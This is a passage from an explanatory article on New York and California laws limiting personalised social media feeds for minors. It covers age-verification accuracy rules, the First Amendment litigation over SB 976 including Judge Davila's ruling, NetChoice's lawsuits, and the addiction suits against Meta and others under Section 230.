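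New York is unusual in setting numerical error limits for age checks. ZwillGen reports that a method may wrongly pass no more than 1% of children aged 8 to 13 and 15% of 17-year-olds. Net Influencer reports that methods must also detect at least 98% of attempts to get round them. An accredited third party must test and certify each method every year. Platforms face penalties of up to $5,000 per violation.

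The limit for 17-year-olds is hard to meet with face scans. If errors average two years and follow a bell curve, as in the earlier example, a service would have to require an estimated age of at least 19.6 to let no more than 15% of 17-year-olds pass. About three-quarters of 18-year-olds would then fail the scan and need another check.

California's duty is less precise. Until the end of 2026, a platform breaks the law only if it actually knows that the user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, it must have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor, according to Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27001*. The attorney general must adopt regulations on how to determine this by the same date. In late November, the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026) still listed them as a proposal, with public comments under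 review. Another state office then has up to 30 working days to check them, so they may be late. The duty is in the statute and does not appear to depend on the regulations.

The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains the proposal, which would require a method for identifying minors to be "reasonably effective" but sets no maximum error rate. The platform would have to publish figures showing how well the method identifies minors. Asking users to state their age would not be enough, and an inconclusive result would not count as proof of adulthood. A platform would also have to consider everything it already knew about the user, including information it used for marketing or choosing content. If its advertising system had classified a user as probably 15, the platform could not ignore that just because the user had passed a face scan.

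Both states require platforms to delete information they collect for age checks once they have used it, with exceptions for legal compliance. But New York's approved methods for checking age can include inferring it from a user's existing activity on the platform. A company that already holds years of viewing records for other purposes may not have to delete them, so a law against building children's feeds from their behaviour could leave many of those records in place.

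### Is a personalised feed speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Technology companies argue that choosing and ordering posts for a teenager is speech, much like a newspaper editor's choice of articles. The states reply that they are regulating data use and product design, and that every post remains available.

Both sides rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. NetChoice is a trade association whose members include Meta and YouTube. The court treated content moderation on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage as protected editorial choice. It left open some questions about feeds driven by users' behaviour, and the California litigation is largely about those questions.

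NetChoice challenged SB 976 in November 2024. The district court blocked some provisions, including one on notifications, but not those on personalised feeds. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, rejected most of NetChoice's claims, as Reuters' *California limits on 'addictive' social media feeds for children largely upheld* (2025) reports. The court reasoned that some feeds express a platform's own message, while others reflect what users' behaviour suggests they want. As a trade association, NetChoice could not show where each member's feed fell between the two, so the companies would have to bring their own cases.

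Google, Meta and TikTok did so, and submitted detailed accounts of how their feeds work, which Judge Edward Davila used against them on 5 August 2026. PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose* describes his order, which divides a feed into two stages. First, the platform removes posts that break its rules. This stage is expressive because people write the rules based on judgements about what is acceptable. Then the platform ranks the remaining posts by predicted engagement. Davila held that this second stage conveys no message and that the resulting feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

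In *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, Stanciuc (2026) reports the judge's example of a platform that promotes cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good.

The companies also argued that engineers make expressive choices when they decide what a feed should maximise. Davila replied that they had not identified any message those choices conveyed. He said that telling users "we think you will find this interesting" was not enough, because it could accompany any post. He also rejected an argument about young people's right to receive information, noting that minors can still search for anything on the platform and that the law allows recommendations in response to a user's deliberate requests.

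### How well the ruling's distinction holds up

The two stages match how engineers describe recommender systems, and the example of cat videos is convincing for a feed that only maximises predicted watching. But some real feeds also involve value judgements. YouTube limits repeated recommendations of ordinary, permitted videos that idealise certain bodies, and X decides how much weight to give likes and reports. Davila anticipated part of this objection by holding that one moderation decision does not make a whole feed expressive, but an appeals court might ask how many such decisions would.

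An essay from AEI, an American think tank, argues that the ruling reads *Moody* too narrowly, because the Supreme Court also protected "presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others". The essay also says that minors can no longer receive such speech efficiently without a parent's permission. The second point has some force for teenagers who would never search for the help they need, like the boy whose father drinks.

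The mirror comparison also makes these systems sound better than they are. A feed that keeps supplying more of what a user consumes, like the host who keeps refilling a guest's bowl of crisps in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, reflects the user's behaviour rather than their interests. This strengthens the state's case for regulation, but it does not settle whether supplying that content is speech.

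If Davila is right, companies would have a better claim to protection when they rank posts by their own values, for example by favouring compassionate posts over insulting ones. Neither state's definition would cover such a ranking anyway if it were the same for every user. For both reasons, platforms have a modest incentive to develop such feeds for teenagers.

The breadth of the definitions could matter more if a higher court decides that personalised feeds are speech. According to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law*, the Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny in upholding another part of SB 976, which makes minors' accounts private by default. Under that test, roughly, a law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. California could defend limits on using watch time to personalise feeds by citing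 the feedback loop, but it would find it harder to explain why a platform needs a parent's permission to honour a child's request for fewer videos about dieting.

### Where the cases stand

Davila's order was preliminary, and he said further evidence could change the result. Later in August he again refused to pause the law (Law360, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). On 10 September the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block the law (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). California responded on 6 October that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children" (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). The appeal still appears to be pending, and California can enforce its rules on feeds in the meantime.

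*NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026) reports that NetChoice has asked a federal judge to block the New York rules before they take effect on 25 January. NetChoice argues that everyone will have to hand over sensitive information so that platforms can screen out minors, and that families already have tools to manage what children see. It also cites injunctions it has won against "similar laws" in California and Arkansas. But the California courts have so far refused to block SB 976's restrictions on personalised feeds, the closest match to New York's.

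NetChoice's privacy argument is better, because a law meant to reduce the use of children's data requires many adults to provide more of theirs. Deletion rules protect those adults only if companies follow the rules.

New York has reused its definition of addictive feeds in another law, which requires warning labels on platforms with addictive features. The New York State Senate's text also counts autoplay and infinite scroll as addictive features, so a platform that switched everyone to a chronological feed might still need the labels. Mion (2026) reports in *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label* that NetChoice is challenging this law as well, arguing that it violates the First Amendment.

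South Carolina's governor signed a law on 5 February 2026 that requires social media sites to limit certain features for children, and an industry lawsuit followed within days (News From The States, *Social media companies challenge SC law requiring protections for young users*, 2026). NetChoice has also sued Vermont over its law on children's use of online services (Dickerson, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, 2026).

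Ohio won an appeal in June over its law restricting minors' use of social media. *netchoice*, a collection of posts by Masnick and Gellis on the technology site Techdirt, criticises the ruling for opening with horror stories and leaving out evidence that social media's effects are more mixed. The decision may encourage other states, but restricting the use of social media raises different issues from restricting ranking by personal data.

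### Lawsuits over harm to young users

The California and New York laws govern platforms' future conduct, while thousands of lawsuits concern harm that plaintiffs say has already happened. Juries had returned verdicts against Meta in social media addiction cases by late March 2026, when Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026) warned supporters of the verdicts to consider the consequences.

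"Addictive design" can include infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications as well as the recommender system, so a verdict about addictive design does not necessarily show that the harm came from the system learning from a teenager's watch time. The verdicts put financial pressure on companies to change their apps, but they are weak evidence about which changes would protect children.

The main legal obstacle for plaintiffs is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from many claims over what their users post. Plaintiffs try to avoid it by suing over the app's design instead of the posts. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 does not protect Meta from the state's claims about design, PPC Land reports.

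On 10 August, the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 addiction lawsuits continue without deciding how far Section 230 protects the companies being sued (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). The court said it could not hear Meta's appeal yet because Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Twenty-nine state attorneys general are among the plaintiffs, and four states were due to take Meta to trial on 18 August, seeking $1.4 trillion.

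Plaintiffs have lost some cases too. In November, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against Meta, Google, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

The companies describe a personalised feed as their own expression when they challenge SB 976, but when they face claims of harm, they rely on a law that protects them because the posts are other people's. These positions are in tension, though they don't strictly contradict each other, since a publisher can make its own choices about material that others wrote. The more a company insists that a feed is its own work, the harder it becomes to attribute the feed's effects entirely to the people who made the videos.
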